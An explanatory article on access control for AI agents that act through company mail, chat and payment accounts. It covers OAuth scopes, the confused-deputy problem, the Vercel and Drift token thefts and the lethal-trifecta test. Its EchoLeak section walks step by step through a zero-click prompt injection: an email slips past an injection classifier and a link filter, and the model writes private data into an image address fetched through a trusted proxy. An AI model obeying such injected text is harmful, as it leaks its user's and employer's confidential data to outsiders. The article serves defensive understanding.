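# Access control for AI agents that use a company's email, chat and financial accounts

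## How an AI agent gets access to mail, chat and money

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may read, change or send what. For decades, most of these programs did fixed jobs. Payroll software, for example, used its access to the company's bank account only to pay salaries. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out through software tools over several steps, so nobody specifies in advance what it will do with its access. Companies now let agents read employees' mail, post in their chat channels and spend money, usually through an employee's account and with permissions the employee already had.

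Two personal agents went on sale or general release in September 2026. OpenAI sells agents called Dots, which schedule meetings, arrange travel, draw up budgets and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Meta's agent, Muse, runs on Meta's servers and can control a user's email, calendar or health information on command, according to *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026).

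Giving an AI agent access to a company's email, chat and financial accounts raises questions of authority (whose permission covers an action) and accountability (who answers for it afterwards). Faster or cheaper computing doesn't answer either question, and may make both harder to answer.

A language model on its own only produces text. Programmers turn it into an agent by adding software that finds requests in that text and sends them to outside systems. Each request, such as one to send a message or read a file, is a tool call. Suppose an employee types "find the printer's invoice and ask Tom whether we've paid it". The model produces a request to search the mailbox, and the software sends it to the mail server. The results come back as text, which the model reads before it produces a request to open one message, and then another to post a question to Tom in the company chat. The employee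 specified none of these three tool calls, which go to two outside systems. Each system has to allow or refuse each call it receives, based mostly on information from the day the employee connected the account.

### One grant, step by step

An outside application once needed a user's password to read their mail. The password let it do anything the user could do, and the user could revoke access only by changing the password everywhere. OAuth, an open standard that the large mail, chat and file services support, replaces the password with an OAuth grant, which is a user's recorded consent for an outside application to use an account.

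Take an invented employee, Dana, whose employer keeps its mail with Microsoft and who wants ChatGPT to work on it.

1. An administrator at Dana's company approves the connection in Microsoft Entra, the service in which the company manages its Microsoft accounts. Some of the permissions require this.
2. Dana selects "Connect" in ChatGPT. Her browser opens a Microsoft page, and the link carries the identity of the requesting application and a list of scopes. A scope is the kind of action a grant allows, such as reading mail or making transfers.
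3. Dana signs in. Her password goes to Microsoft and never to OpenAI.
4. Microsoft shows a consent screen with the application's name and the scopes, and Dana accepts. If the administrator has already consented for the whole company, Microsoft may skip this screen, in which case Dana never sees the list.
5. Microsoft sends the browser back to ChatGPT with a one-time code. OpenAI's server presents the code, together with a credential of its own, and receives two tokens in return. A token is the string an application presents to use a grant.
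6. OpenAI's server stores both. The access token accompanies every request and typically expires after an hour or so. The refresh token lasts far longer, often for months, and its one use is to fetch new access tokens.

The refresh token lets the assistant keep reading Dana's mail while she is away. In Microsoft's scheme, an application requests this token through the "offline_access" scope.

It is the first of fourteen permissions that OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists for the email app alone. Others let ChatGPT read, change and send mail, do the same in mailboxes that colleagues share with the user, and edit contacts. Some serve small conveniences, such as reading the mailbox settings so that ChatGPT can answer in the user's time zone. An administrator can remove a permission only after switching off every ChatGPT action that depends on it. On the final Microsoft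 screen, the administrator can only accept the whole request or cancel it.

Individual users of Google's services face much the same choice. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* says they can connect fewer Google apps but must approve every permission listed for each app they connect. Muse gives users one finer choice, letting them decide whether the agent only reads their mail or also sends it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

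Chat services work the same way, with scopes for reading channels and posting in them. Payments vary more. In the United States, Dots can buy things through ChatGPT Wallet once the user approves (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a card number that works only once. The shop never receives the real card details, and a thief who copied the number after the purchase couldn't use it.

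Some agents don't use OAuth for part of their work. Dots can sign in to websites with logins from a password manager, and Meta stores the passwords that users share so that Muse can use them without the model seeing them. This keeps the password out of the model's text, where it might leak. But it doesn't limit what the agent can do after signing in, because an ordinary login includes no scopes for the website to enforce and may not show that a program is using it.

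### What the mail server can check

Suppose Microsoft's mail server receives a request at 3 a.m. to send a message from Dana's mailbox to an address outside the company. The server can confirm that the token is genuine and unexpired, that Microsoft issued it to the ChatGPT application for Dana's account, and that its scopes include sending mail. It can also log the time of the request and the network address it came from.

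The request doesn't show what led to the message, which Dana's employer would want to know afterwards. Dana may have asked for it, a task she scheduled in March may have produced it, or a newsletter in her inbox may have prompted the model to send it. The request would look the same in all three cases. The server usually can't be certain that OpenAI sent the request either, because the access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it. If a thief copies the token and makes the same request, only an unfamiliar network address or an odd pattern of use might reveal the theft.

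Dana also does not have to start each task herself. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, eligible users can set up tasks that run whenever a new message arrives in Gmail or in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. Dana chose the rule, but whoever wrote the message triggers the run, and for email that can be anyone.

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may do what it is asking to do. Dana's token is used for both checks. It identifies an application and an account, and its scopes list the kinds of action allowed. Neither check depends on whether Dana wanted the message sent, so the mail server is working correctly even if she didn't.

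A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority counts when a system decides whether to allow an action. Dana and her employer are both principals. Dana is also the agent's owner, the person it works for. Anyone else who can send the agent messages is a non-owner. The newsletter's writer is a non-owner with no authority over Dana's mailbox, but the newsletter's text reaches the model by the same route as her other mail.

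Authority often passes through more people and systems than this. If Dana's team shares an invoices mailbox, the company has given her access to it, and she has given ChatGPT access to her account. Security engineers call this a delegation chain, in which authority passes from a person to an agent and on to other agents or services. According to OpenAI's instructions for Outlook, ChatGPT can send mail from a shared mailbox, or on its behalf, if the connected account has the right to do so. A supplier who receives such a message sees the name of the invoices team. Someone has to combine records from Microsoft and OpenAI to find out that a model wrote the message through a connection Dana set up.

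OpenAI adds its own controls on top of the provider's permissions. Users can tell ChatGPT when to ask before it reads something or acts, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that they also define what a dot may do by itself. These settings can be much more precise than scopes, but OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that they govern how an app is used once access exists and do not change the provider's permissions. If Dana tells ChatGPT to ask before sending, OpenAI's software will hold the message until she agrees, but Microsoft's server would still accept the same token for sending at any moment. Her instruction protects her only as long as every request passes through OpenAI's software, so it would not stop someone who has copied the token from using it elsewhere.

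### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

Under the long-standing rule of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task needs. The rule is fairly easy to follow for payroll software, because its task stays the same from month to month. It is harder to follow for an AI agent, because the agent's task can change with each request from its owner.

Dana wants her assistant to summarize her mail in the morning, which requires permission to read it, and to answer one of the messages in the afternoon, which requires permission to send. If she grants both at the start, the assistant can send mail even on days when it only writes summaries. If she grants only reading, it stops halfway through the afternoon's task, and she has to go back to the consent screen and perhaps to an administrator. People understandably choose the broad grant, because the narrow one causes small interruptions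 every day, while the broad one may never cause any harm.

Scopes are also imprecise because they specify a kind of action but do little to limit what it applies to. Permission to read Dana's mail covers a redundancy plan as well as a lunch menu. OpenAI lets administrators of its Enterprise plan exclude Outlook messages with chosen sensitivity labels, but this protects the redundancy plan only if someone has labelled it. The problem is more serious with payments, since a scope for making transfers may not fix the payee or the amount. A research design called PAuth tries to close this gap.

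Access also tends to grow. When OpenAI adds new actions to its Outlook app, the administrator's settings determine whether the company enables all of them, only those that read, or none. Enabling them all saves the work of reviewing each one, but the company may then approve an action before anyone there knows it exists. An action that needs a further Microsoft permission will still wait for that approval.

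### The confused deputy

Even if Dana's company has done all this well and her assistant has exactly the scopes it needs, the assistant can still use them to do harm on behalf of someone who has none. Programmers knew about this problem long before language models existed. The standard account of it involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run.

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the systems architect Norm Hardy, describes an event from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file called STAT in its own directory, SYSX, so the engineers let it write to any file in that directory. SYSX also held BILL, a file with the company's billing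 information.

A customer learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler write to BILL because the compiler had a licence for that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write in any directory but the customer's own, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names that begin with SYSX, but some people were entitled to put files there. It could refuse the name BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author finished it, but became wrong when someone else later gave the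 compiler a licence for an unrelated purpose.

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the customer who ran it and some from Tymshare, and when it asked to open a file, it could not indicate which authority it was using. This kind of access is called ambient authority, which a program can use just by naming a resource, without showing on whose behalf it acts. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use that authority for someone who lacks it.

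Tymshare's engineers first added a command that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using. That would have blocked the request for BILL, but some of their applications soon needed more than two such roles, and authority over things other than files had to be handled separately. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and carry the permission to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the customer would give the compiler a capability for one output file. The customer couldn't give it a capability for BILL because the customer doesn't have one. The compiler would hold a separate capability for STAT and use it only for the statistics.

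An agent with an OAuth grant is in the same position as the compiler, and Dana's grant corresponds to the licence for SYSX. A stranger who emails Dana cannot open her mailbox, but the agent, which can open it, may read what the stranger sends. The agent's case is harder than the compiler's because a language model receives its owner's request and the stranger's email as one run of text, and nothing in the model reliably keeps the two apart. The compiler received the customer's file name as a separate input, so a programmer could in principle mark it as coming from the customer.

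Attackers can misuse an agent's access through prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a supplier's email might contain a line telling any assistant that reads it to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction, the mail server forwards the messages because the request carries a valid token with the right scopes.

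Hardy's remedy works for some agent tasks. If Dana wants one report summarised, her software could in principle give the agent access only to that report, and an injected instruction to open her other files would fail. The remedy works less well for the jobs people most want an agent to do. The compiler's customer could name the one file he wanted, but a request like "Deal with my inbox" covers every message in the inbox and everyone Dana might write to.

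### Thirty thousand grants

A careful person can manage most of this for one assistant and one mailbox by paying attention, but not for a whole company, and the number of agents is rising quickly.

When OpenAI launched its Dots agents on 29 September 2026, it offered them to individuals only on its Pro plan, which starts at $100. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave their heavy use of computing as one reason. On 2 December the company extended them to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost, and said that efficiency gains had made this possible. *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement, says that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and that users can reach their dots by text message and through the workplace chat services Slack and Teams. Muse, which Meta began to release in the United States in September,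 is free for most uses.

Companies get these agents too, sometimes without asking for them. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots are available worldwide on the Business plans and "enabled by default" on Enterprise. Ortiz gives a later date for the default, saying that it takes effect when a free trial for companies, which runs through 13 January, ends. The default means that a company can have agents without anyone there deciding to, but it does not by itself give them access to anyone's mailbox. For most apps, each user still has to sign in to an account before ChatGPT can retrieve anything, according to OpenAI's guidance for administrators.

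Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, and each uses three agents, perhaps a general assistant, one for sales or code, and one that takes notes in meetings. If each agent has five connections (mail, calendar, chat, files and an expense account), the company has 30,000 connections in total.

2,000 employees × 3 agents × 5 connections = 30,000 grants

The company's chief information security officer (CISO) would like someone to check whether the employee still needs each grant and whether its scopes are too broad. At two minutes per grant, which is short for a list of fourteen permissions, reviewing them all once would take 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks for one person. Repeating the review every three months would keep two people busy all year.

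Even that review would miss the risks of combining permissions, because it checks each grant separately. An agent that reads mail and posts in chat can carry text from the first to the second. An agent with five connections has up to 20 such routes between services, and the company's 6,000 agents have up to 120,000 in total. Read-only connections reduce that number, and many of the remaining routes are harmless. But it is dangerous for one agent to have permission both to read mail from strangers and to pay expenses, even though each permission may look reasonable on its own line of the spreadsheet.

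Suppose the price of running an agent halves, and employees find more tasks worth giving to one. If each employee goes from three agents to six, the company has 60,000 grants, with the same 2,000 employees and probably the same CISO responsible for them.

Cheaper computing also makes reviewing access somewhat cheaper, because software can list grants that nobody has used for ninety days or flag an assistant that has permission to send mail but never does. Meta already automates review while its agent, Muse, is working. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs alongside Muse and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. The Sentinel asks the user when it needs permission.

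These improvements are well worth adopting, but they work best on questions that the company's records can answer. Whether Dana's assistant should be able to write to suppliers in the invoices team's name depends on what the company wants done on its behalf. Someone needs the authority to make that decision and has to answer for it if it goes badly. If the company delegates the decision to another program, that program also has authority over the company's mailboxes, and the CISO has to find out who is accountable for it.

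When someone leaves, the company has to answer this question by their last day. On Dana's last day, it has fifteen grants to deal with, and some of them support tasks that colleagues rely on without knowing whose account the tasks use. Disconnecting an account in ChatGPT stops future access through that account, but other connections can stay active. The conversations, saved files and memories that ChatGPT created from her mail also remain until someone deletes them.

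## The Vercel breach of April 2026: stolen access held by an AI tool

OpenAI's servers store the tokens for Dana's mailbox, and every other company whose agent she connects may store its own tokens. In spring 2026 an attacker stole tokens from one such company, Context.ai, and used one to get into Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other businesses. At least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's product, though Vercel itself was not a customer.

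### From a consent screen to customers' passwords

In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a workspace where AI agents helped people build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), published on 19 April, the Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings apparently let the employee grant these permissions in the company's Google Workspace, which holds its mail, files and calendars.

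In March 2026 someone broke into the servers that Context.ai rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Context.ai says it detected and stopped the intrusion, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one affected customer and shut the consumer product down. It learned only in April, partly from information Vercel supplied, that the intruder had probably copied users' OAuth tokens as well.

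How the intruder first got in is less certain. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) traces the break-in to February, when the computer of a Context.ai employee who had been downloading cheat scripts for the game Roblox was infected with Lumma Stealer, a program that collects saved passwords and login data. Hudson Rock, which sells intelligence about such infections, had no other infection at Context.ai on record and called the connection "highly probable". Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement as one of its grounds, but that statement doesn't mention malware. Trend Micro first dated the start of the attack to June 2024, then corrected this on 21 April, reducing its estimate of the intrusion's length from 22 months to about two.

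According to Vercel's own bulletin (2026), the attacker used the access gained at Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and then used that account to reach the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved through Vercel's systems and began to list and decrypt customers' environment variables. An environment variable is a named setting that a program reads when it runs. Customers often use these variables to store database passwords and the keys to payment or cloud services.

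Vercel has not explained how the attacker got from a token to control of the whole Google account, which an ordinary OAuth grant wouldn't provide. It is also unclear how the attacker then got into Vercel's internal systems. Trend Micro suggests the attacker may have used single sign-on (one company login that opens many services), passwords found in mail or files, or another connected tool.

Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading its value back. Variables were unmarked by default, and the attacker read unmarked ones. When Vercel announced the breach, it had no evidence that the attacker had read any sensitive variables, according to The Hacker News (2026). Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, said that the company encrypted all variables in storage. That protects them from someone who steals a disk, but Vercel's systems would decrypt an unmarked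 variable for an account with the right access, which the attacker had.

Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a few more accounts. It closed the incident on 16 October without publishing a total. Even a few customers could have had a lot of work, since Trend Micro estimates that one project commonly contains 10 to 30 variables. One customer reported that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, about a leaked key that he said existed only in Vercel. This is one person's report and doesn't show that Vercel knew of the breach by then.

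Most of the permission checks passed. Google had a real user's consent on record and received a genuine token, and Vercel's systems received requests from a real employee's account. No check covered whether that employee had the authority to give an outside company access to Vercel's mail and files. By leaving the setting open, Vercel had in effect given its employees that authority, perhaps without anyone deciding to. Vercel traced the incident to Context.ai in its bulletin, while Context.ai pointed to Vercel's settings in its statement, and both seem to be right.

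### The Drift thefts of August 2025

Eight months earlier, a larger theft had happened in much the same way. Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft that talks to potential customers on a business's website. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, the service where they keep their customer records, so Drift held tokens that gave access to those records.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, describes the campaign. From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce systems. The attacker counted the accounts, users and support cases in a system, then copied the records and searched them for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. People paste these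 credentials into support cases, so customer records can give an attacker access to other systems.

Austin Larsen, the lead author of Google's report, told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though the report gives no total. The attacker also stole data from outside Salesforce, using tokens from the Drift Email integration on 9 August to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens worked only for accounts specifically connected to Drift, so the attacker couldn't use them to read anyone else's mail at the same company. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the campaign began.

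A similar breach happened in June 2026 at Klue, which sells business intelligence software. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), an attacker used a stolen GitHub credential to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' systems, and the code collected Salesforce access and refresh tokens. Poireault (2026) reports in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* that at least five of the affected companies were cybersecurity firms.

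SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the Drift and Klue thefts to one criminal group, ShinyHunters. Someone using that name offered to sell Vercel's data for $2 million, but Larsen thinks the seller was probably an imposter.

### Approving applications and narrowing their scopes

A company's Google administrator can require employees to get approval before they connect an outside application to their work accounts. This would have stopped the Vercel breach at the consent screen unless the administrator had approved AI Office Suite, and it was probably the most important missing control. However, somebody has to review the requests, and some employees will avoid the wait by pasting company documents into a personal account, where the administrator can't see them.

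Administrator approval would have done much less to prevent the Drift thefts. Businesses had connected Drift on purpose, and an administrator who reviewed it in July 2025 would have found a known vendor with a sensible use for customer records. A review reflects what the company knows about a vendor that day, and the vendor's tokens may be stolen a year later.

Administrators may be reducing the number of permissions in use. *Lost in Permissions* (2026), a study of 1,069 Microsoft 365 applications, found that applications in a working company's system tended to request fewer permissions than those from Microsoft's marketplace. The study gives filtering by administrators as a likely reason, but the two groups may also contain different types of application.

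Narrow scopes limit what a thief can reach with a stolen token. If the employee's grant had covered only files that AI Office Suite itself created, the token would have opened some presentations and spreadsheets, and the attacker would have had a much harder time reaching the rest of the account. The agents would also have been less useful without access to the employee's mail and existing documents. For Drift, even a well-chosen scope would have included many of the records the thief wanted, because a sales tool needs customer records.

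### Tokens that expire sooner or work for only one client

An access token's short life helps when a thief copies only that token, perhaps from a log file. But an intruder on a company's servers can take the refresh token too, as the attacker did at Klue. Changing the user's password generally doesn't help, because OAuth tokens survive password changes, as Trend Micro points out. Shutting down the product doesn't cancel a token that someone has already copied. The grant has to expire or be revoked by the user, an administrator, the application's owner or the provider.

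If grants expired after thirty days without use, an employee who tried an AI tool once in the autumn would have no working grant to steal in March. Neither company has said when the Vercel employee signed up or how much they used the product. The rule would have done little for businesses that used Drift every day, since their grants would never have expired. Shorter limits that applied even to grants in use would interrupt scheduled tasks and make people return more often to the consent screen, which they may well accept without reading.

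A provider can also bind a token to one application. The application creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The provider links the token to the public key, and each request must carry a new signature made with the private key. If a thief has copied only the token, the server rejects their requests.

This protects well against someone who finds a token in a log or a stolen backup. It is weaker against someone who controls the application's servers, as Context.ai's intruder may have done, because that person may find the private key there too. Special hardware can keep the key from leaving the server, but it will still produce signatures for whoever controls the software. At Klue, the attacker's code was inside the service that used the tokens, so it could perhaps have sent properly signed requests.

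### Keeping the credential away from the agent

Even with all of these controls, the agent's software still holds a token it can use repeatedly. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "authorization by exposure". If a prompt injection or a faulty tool exposes the token once, an attacker can keep using it after the agent's task ends. The paper cites an audit of 17,022 agent skills (reusable packages of instructions and code) that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of them, about 3%.

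The alternative is a custodian, a separate program that holds the credential and makes requests for the agent. Two research designs work this way. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that selects the permissions an agent's plan requires. An intermediary then handles the agent's requests during that session without giving the agent the reusable credentials, according to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026).

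SUDP goes further and asks for approval of each operation:

1. The agent proposes one exact operation, such as sending a particular file to a particular address.
2. The user reviews it and approves it with an authenticator, such as a passkey on a phone. The signature covers that operation and a one-time value, so nobody can reuse the approval or attach it to something else. The approval also carries a key that unlocks the stored credential.
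3. The custodian checks the approval, unlocks the credential, performs the operation and returns only the result to the agent.

The key in the second step would have mattered at Context.ai, because an intruder who copied a SUDP custodian's storage would get only encrypted credentials. The intruder couldn't decrypt them, since part of what unlocks them stays with the user. A simpler custodian that kept the tokens and their key on the same servers would protect the tokens from a misled agent but not from this intruder. MiniScope's intermediary would have helped at Context.ai only if the intruder couldn't get into it.

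SUDP has a security gap while an operation is running, because the unlocked credential is in the custodian's memory. Yu and colleagues prove that their design meets six of their seven security requirements, but it needs protected hardware to close this gap. The software adds less than a millisecond to each call, so the main burden is the time the user spends on approvals. If Dana asks an assistant to answer fifty messages, she must give fifty approvals, and by the thirtieth she may not be reading them. A task scheduled for 3 a.m. would have to wait until she wakes up. The protocol also lets another agent give the approval, which saves her time but means that a program again controls what happens in her name.

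Vercel could have limited the damage at the last step, however the attacker got in. According to The Hacker News, Vercel announced on 20 April that new environment variables would be "sensitive" by default. This will slightly annoy developers, who can no longer look up a value they forget and may have to replace it. But it protects passwords that would previously have stayed readable because a developer forgot to mark them as sensitive.

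### Whether the risk is new

Some security writers think that agents have only made an old problem more visible. The opinion article *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026) takes this view, describing agents as amplifying existing risks through the access they inherit. The Vercel breach is strong evidence for it. No account of the breach describes a prompt injection or a deceived model. The attacker took a token from a server and used it, and could have done the same to a company that made a calendar add-on.

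Rauch said he strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attack, because of the attacker's speed and knowledge of Vercel. CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems* quotes him on logs that show "rapid and comprehensive" requests. An ordinary script can also produce rapid requests. Even if Rauch is right, the AI was one of the attacker's tools. Context.ai held the token because of its own agents, but they played no other part in the theft.

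Jaime Blasco, the chief technology officer of Nudge Security, accepts the first half of the argument, telling The Hacker News that "none of this required a novel AI attack technique." But he thinks agents make the old problem worse, because the companies that offer them hold many broad access grants and are often too young to have mature security programmes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's flexibility tempts developers to give it a wide set of tools and credentials at the start. Microsoft (2026) adds that one wrong permission may do more damage with an agent than with a traditional automated account, because an agent can work across several systems in a single task.

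There is little data on whether AI tools request more access than other software. Excessive access is common even without them. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 applications from Google's Workspace marketplace and found that most required permission to read and write freely but needed only a small part of that data. This is a rough measure, because the study inferred what each application needed from its description. In *Lost in Permissions*, several marketplace applications requested more than 20 permissions. ChatGPT's Outlook email app lists fourteen, which is a lot but within the range that companies already accept from other software. Showing that AI tools are worse would require comparing them with other applications that do similar work, which these figures don't do.

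The claim that agents keep access for longer has a similar weakness, because forgotten applications of every kind keep their grants. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports that dormant agents retain their credentials and system access. *CreepScope* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from whether each request is allowed, since an agent can make only permitted requests and still have access long after it needs any. Agents could still make the number of forgotten grants much larger, because people try so many of them.

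There is better evidence that agents and ordinary applications differ in how they use permissions a task doesn't need. In an ordinary application, a surplus permission usually goes unused until a thief or a programming error exploits it, whereas an agent may use it during normal work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an experiment with 11 agents and 544 scenarios in which a lower-privilege tool was sufficient for the task. Six of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in more than 30% of cases.

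## EchoLeak: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak its user's data

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed in 2025, could have let an outsider obtain a company's private data. The outsider would email an employee and wait for the employee to use Copilot. Unlike the Vercel attacker, who needed a stolen token, the outsider would not have needed any token or password.

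Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office applications. When an employee asks a question, Copilot's software searches the mail, files and chats that the employee can read, then gives the question and the relevant passages to a language model.

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, discovered the flaw and described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later academic case study from George Washington University, analyses the attack and relies mainly on what Aim Labs had published.

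### From the inbox to an outsider's server

Suppose Dana's company uses Copilot and an outsider wants its secrets.

1. The outsider sends Dana an email. The mail server checks it for spam and malware. The message is plain text, and anyone may write to Dana, so it arrives.
2. A Microsoft classifier checks for prompt injection before the email's text can reach the model. The email passes because its instructions seem to address a human reader and never mention Copilot or AI.
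3. Dana asks Copilot an ordinary question, perhaps about parental leave. The software checks that she may read each item it retrieves, and she may, because the items are her own mail and her company's files. The outsider's email is among them, since Aim Labs designed it to match many common office questions.
4. The model receives Dana's question, the private files and the email as one text. No permission check runs at this point. Following the email's instructions, the model picks out the most sensitive information it has and writes it into a web address.
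5. Copilot's software checks the answer for links to outside websites and removes them. The filter recognises the usual way of writing a link but misses a rarer one, so the address stays.
6. The address is that of an image, which Dana's browser tries to load as soon as the answer appears. The browser checks a list of sites from which Microsoft allows images. The outsider's server isn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service is, and that service fetches whatever address it receives. The outsider's server logs the request, including Dana's data.

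Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because Dana never has to open the email or follow a link. Copilot usually names the sources of an answer, which might have led her to the email, but the email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. According to Reddy and Gujral, a victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

The outsider could get only what was in the model's context, which held the conversation, the retrieved passages and a few details such as names. This was much less than the whole mailbox, but the outsider didn't need to know which secrets the company had, because the model selected the information to leak.

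### Misusing borrowed authority

Of the five checks, only the one in step 3 concerned the right to read the data, and it correctly allowed access because Dana may read those files. The software had no way to record that, by step 4, the model was using her access to carry out someone else's instructions. Copilot was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because the outsider used Dana's authority through it.

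Stronger authentication wouldn't have helped, because Dana really had signed in. Shorter-lived tokens wouldn't have helped either, because the outsider never held one. Microsoft (2025) also warns that an injected instruction could make an assistant send malicious links to the user's colleagues. Those messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they would come from the user's real account.

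Copilot had little power to act. Reddy and Gujral note that it couldn't send email on its own, so an administrator reviewing its permissions might have considered it safely read-only. Few people would expect that displaying an answer could send data out of the company.

The Teams service in step 6 was a second confused deputy. Microsoft had listed it as a trusted site because Microsoft runs it, and the outsider used it to reach a server that nobody had approved.

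Ravia also likens Copilot to a confused deputy, though he doesn't use that name. He proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The term is unrelated to OAuth scopes. He argues that a specific name helps engineers build a specific defence, as happened with one common type of memory error.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks the new name is unnecessary. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (2025), a short comment on Ravia's post, he says the underlying fault has always been that models can't take account of where text came from. Willison seems right about the cause, but Ravia's definition is still useful because it implies that an email from outside the company should have no influence over what happens to files from inside it, a rule that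 software could enforce.

### Five months to a repair

Aim Security's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot operated and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, according to the company's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Gruss said Microsoft attempted a repair in April but found related problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full repair to May, and Microsoft and Aim Security disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Gruss called five months to fix the flaw "on the (very) high side" and said Microsoft had needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

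The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives two severity scores out of 10. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3, or "critical", and the US standards institute NIST scored it 7.5, or "high". Microsoft assumed that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component to resources protected by a different authority, and that an attacker could tamper with some data. NIST assumed neither. Microsoft's assumption about the spread of damage fits better, because the fault was in Copilot and the attacker would have taken Dana's files.

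Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, describes the flaw as "fully mitigated" and not exploited. A spokesperson told Goldman that Microsoft had dealt with it before it affected customers, and Aim Labs knew of no victims either. Victims would have been unlikely to notice the attack, so the conclusion that there were none presumably depends on what Microsoft could see in its own systems.

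Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. This protected every company at once, but for five months they had depended on a repair they didn't know they needed. It is unclear whether they could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack, but Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says that companies can set Copilot to ignore outside email. Microsoft may have added that setting with the repair, since Reddy and Gujral mention reports that its patches introduced such options.

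### The lethal trifecta

Five days after the disclosure, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described a simple test for this kind of danger. An agent is at risk if it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

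Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's Bard. That list seems to contradict Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak, which was also a demonstration, was the first known case of prompt injection causing real data theft from a working product. Ravia makes the narrower and more plausible claim that in earlier attacks the user had to point the assistant at the harmful material, or the attacker could take only very limited data.

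An ordinary mail assistant has all three parts of the trifecta by design. Permission to read Dana's mail gives it both access to private data and exposure to untrusted content, because her inbox holds confidential contracts alongside messages from strangers, and no OAuth scope separates them. Permission to reply lets it send data out. Removing any one of the three would prevent the theft but make the assistant less useful to Dana.

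Dana's company could use sensitivity labels to keep private data away from the assistant. Administrators can use these labels with Copilot much as they can with ChatGPT. But Dana then couldn't ask the assistant about a confidential contract while negotiating it, which may be when she most needs help.

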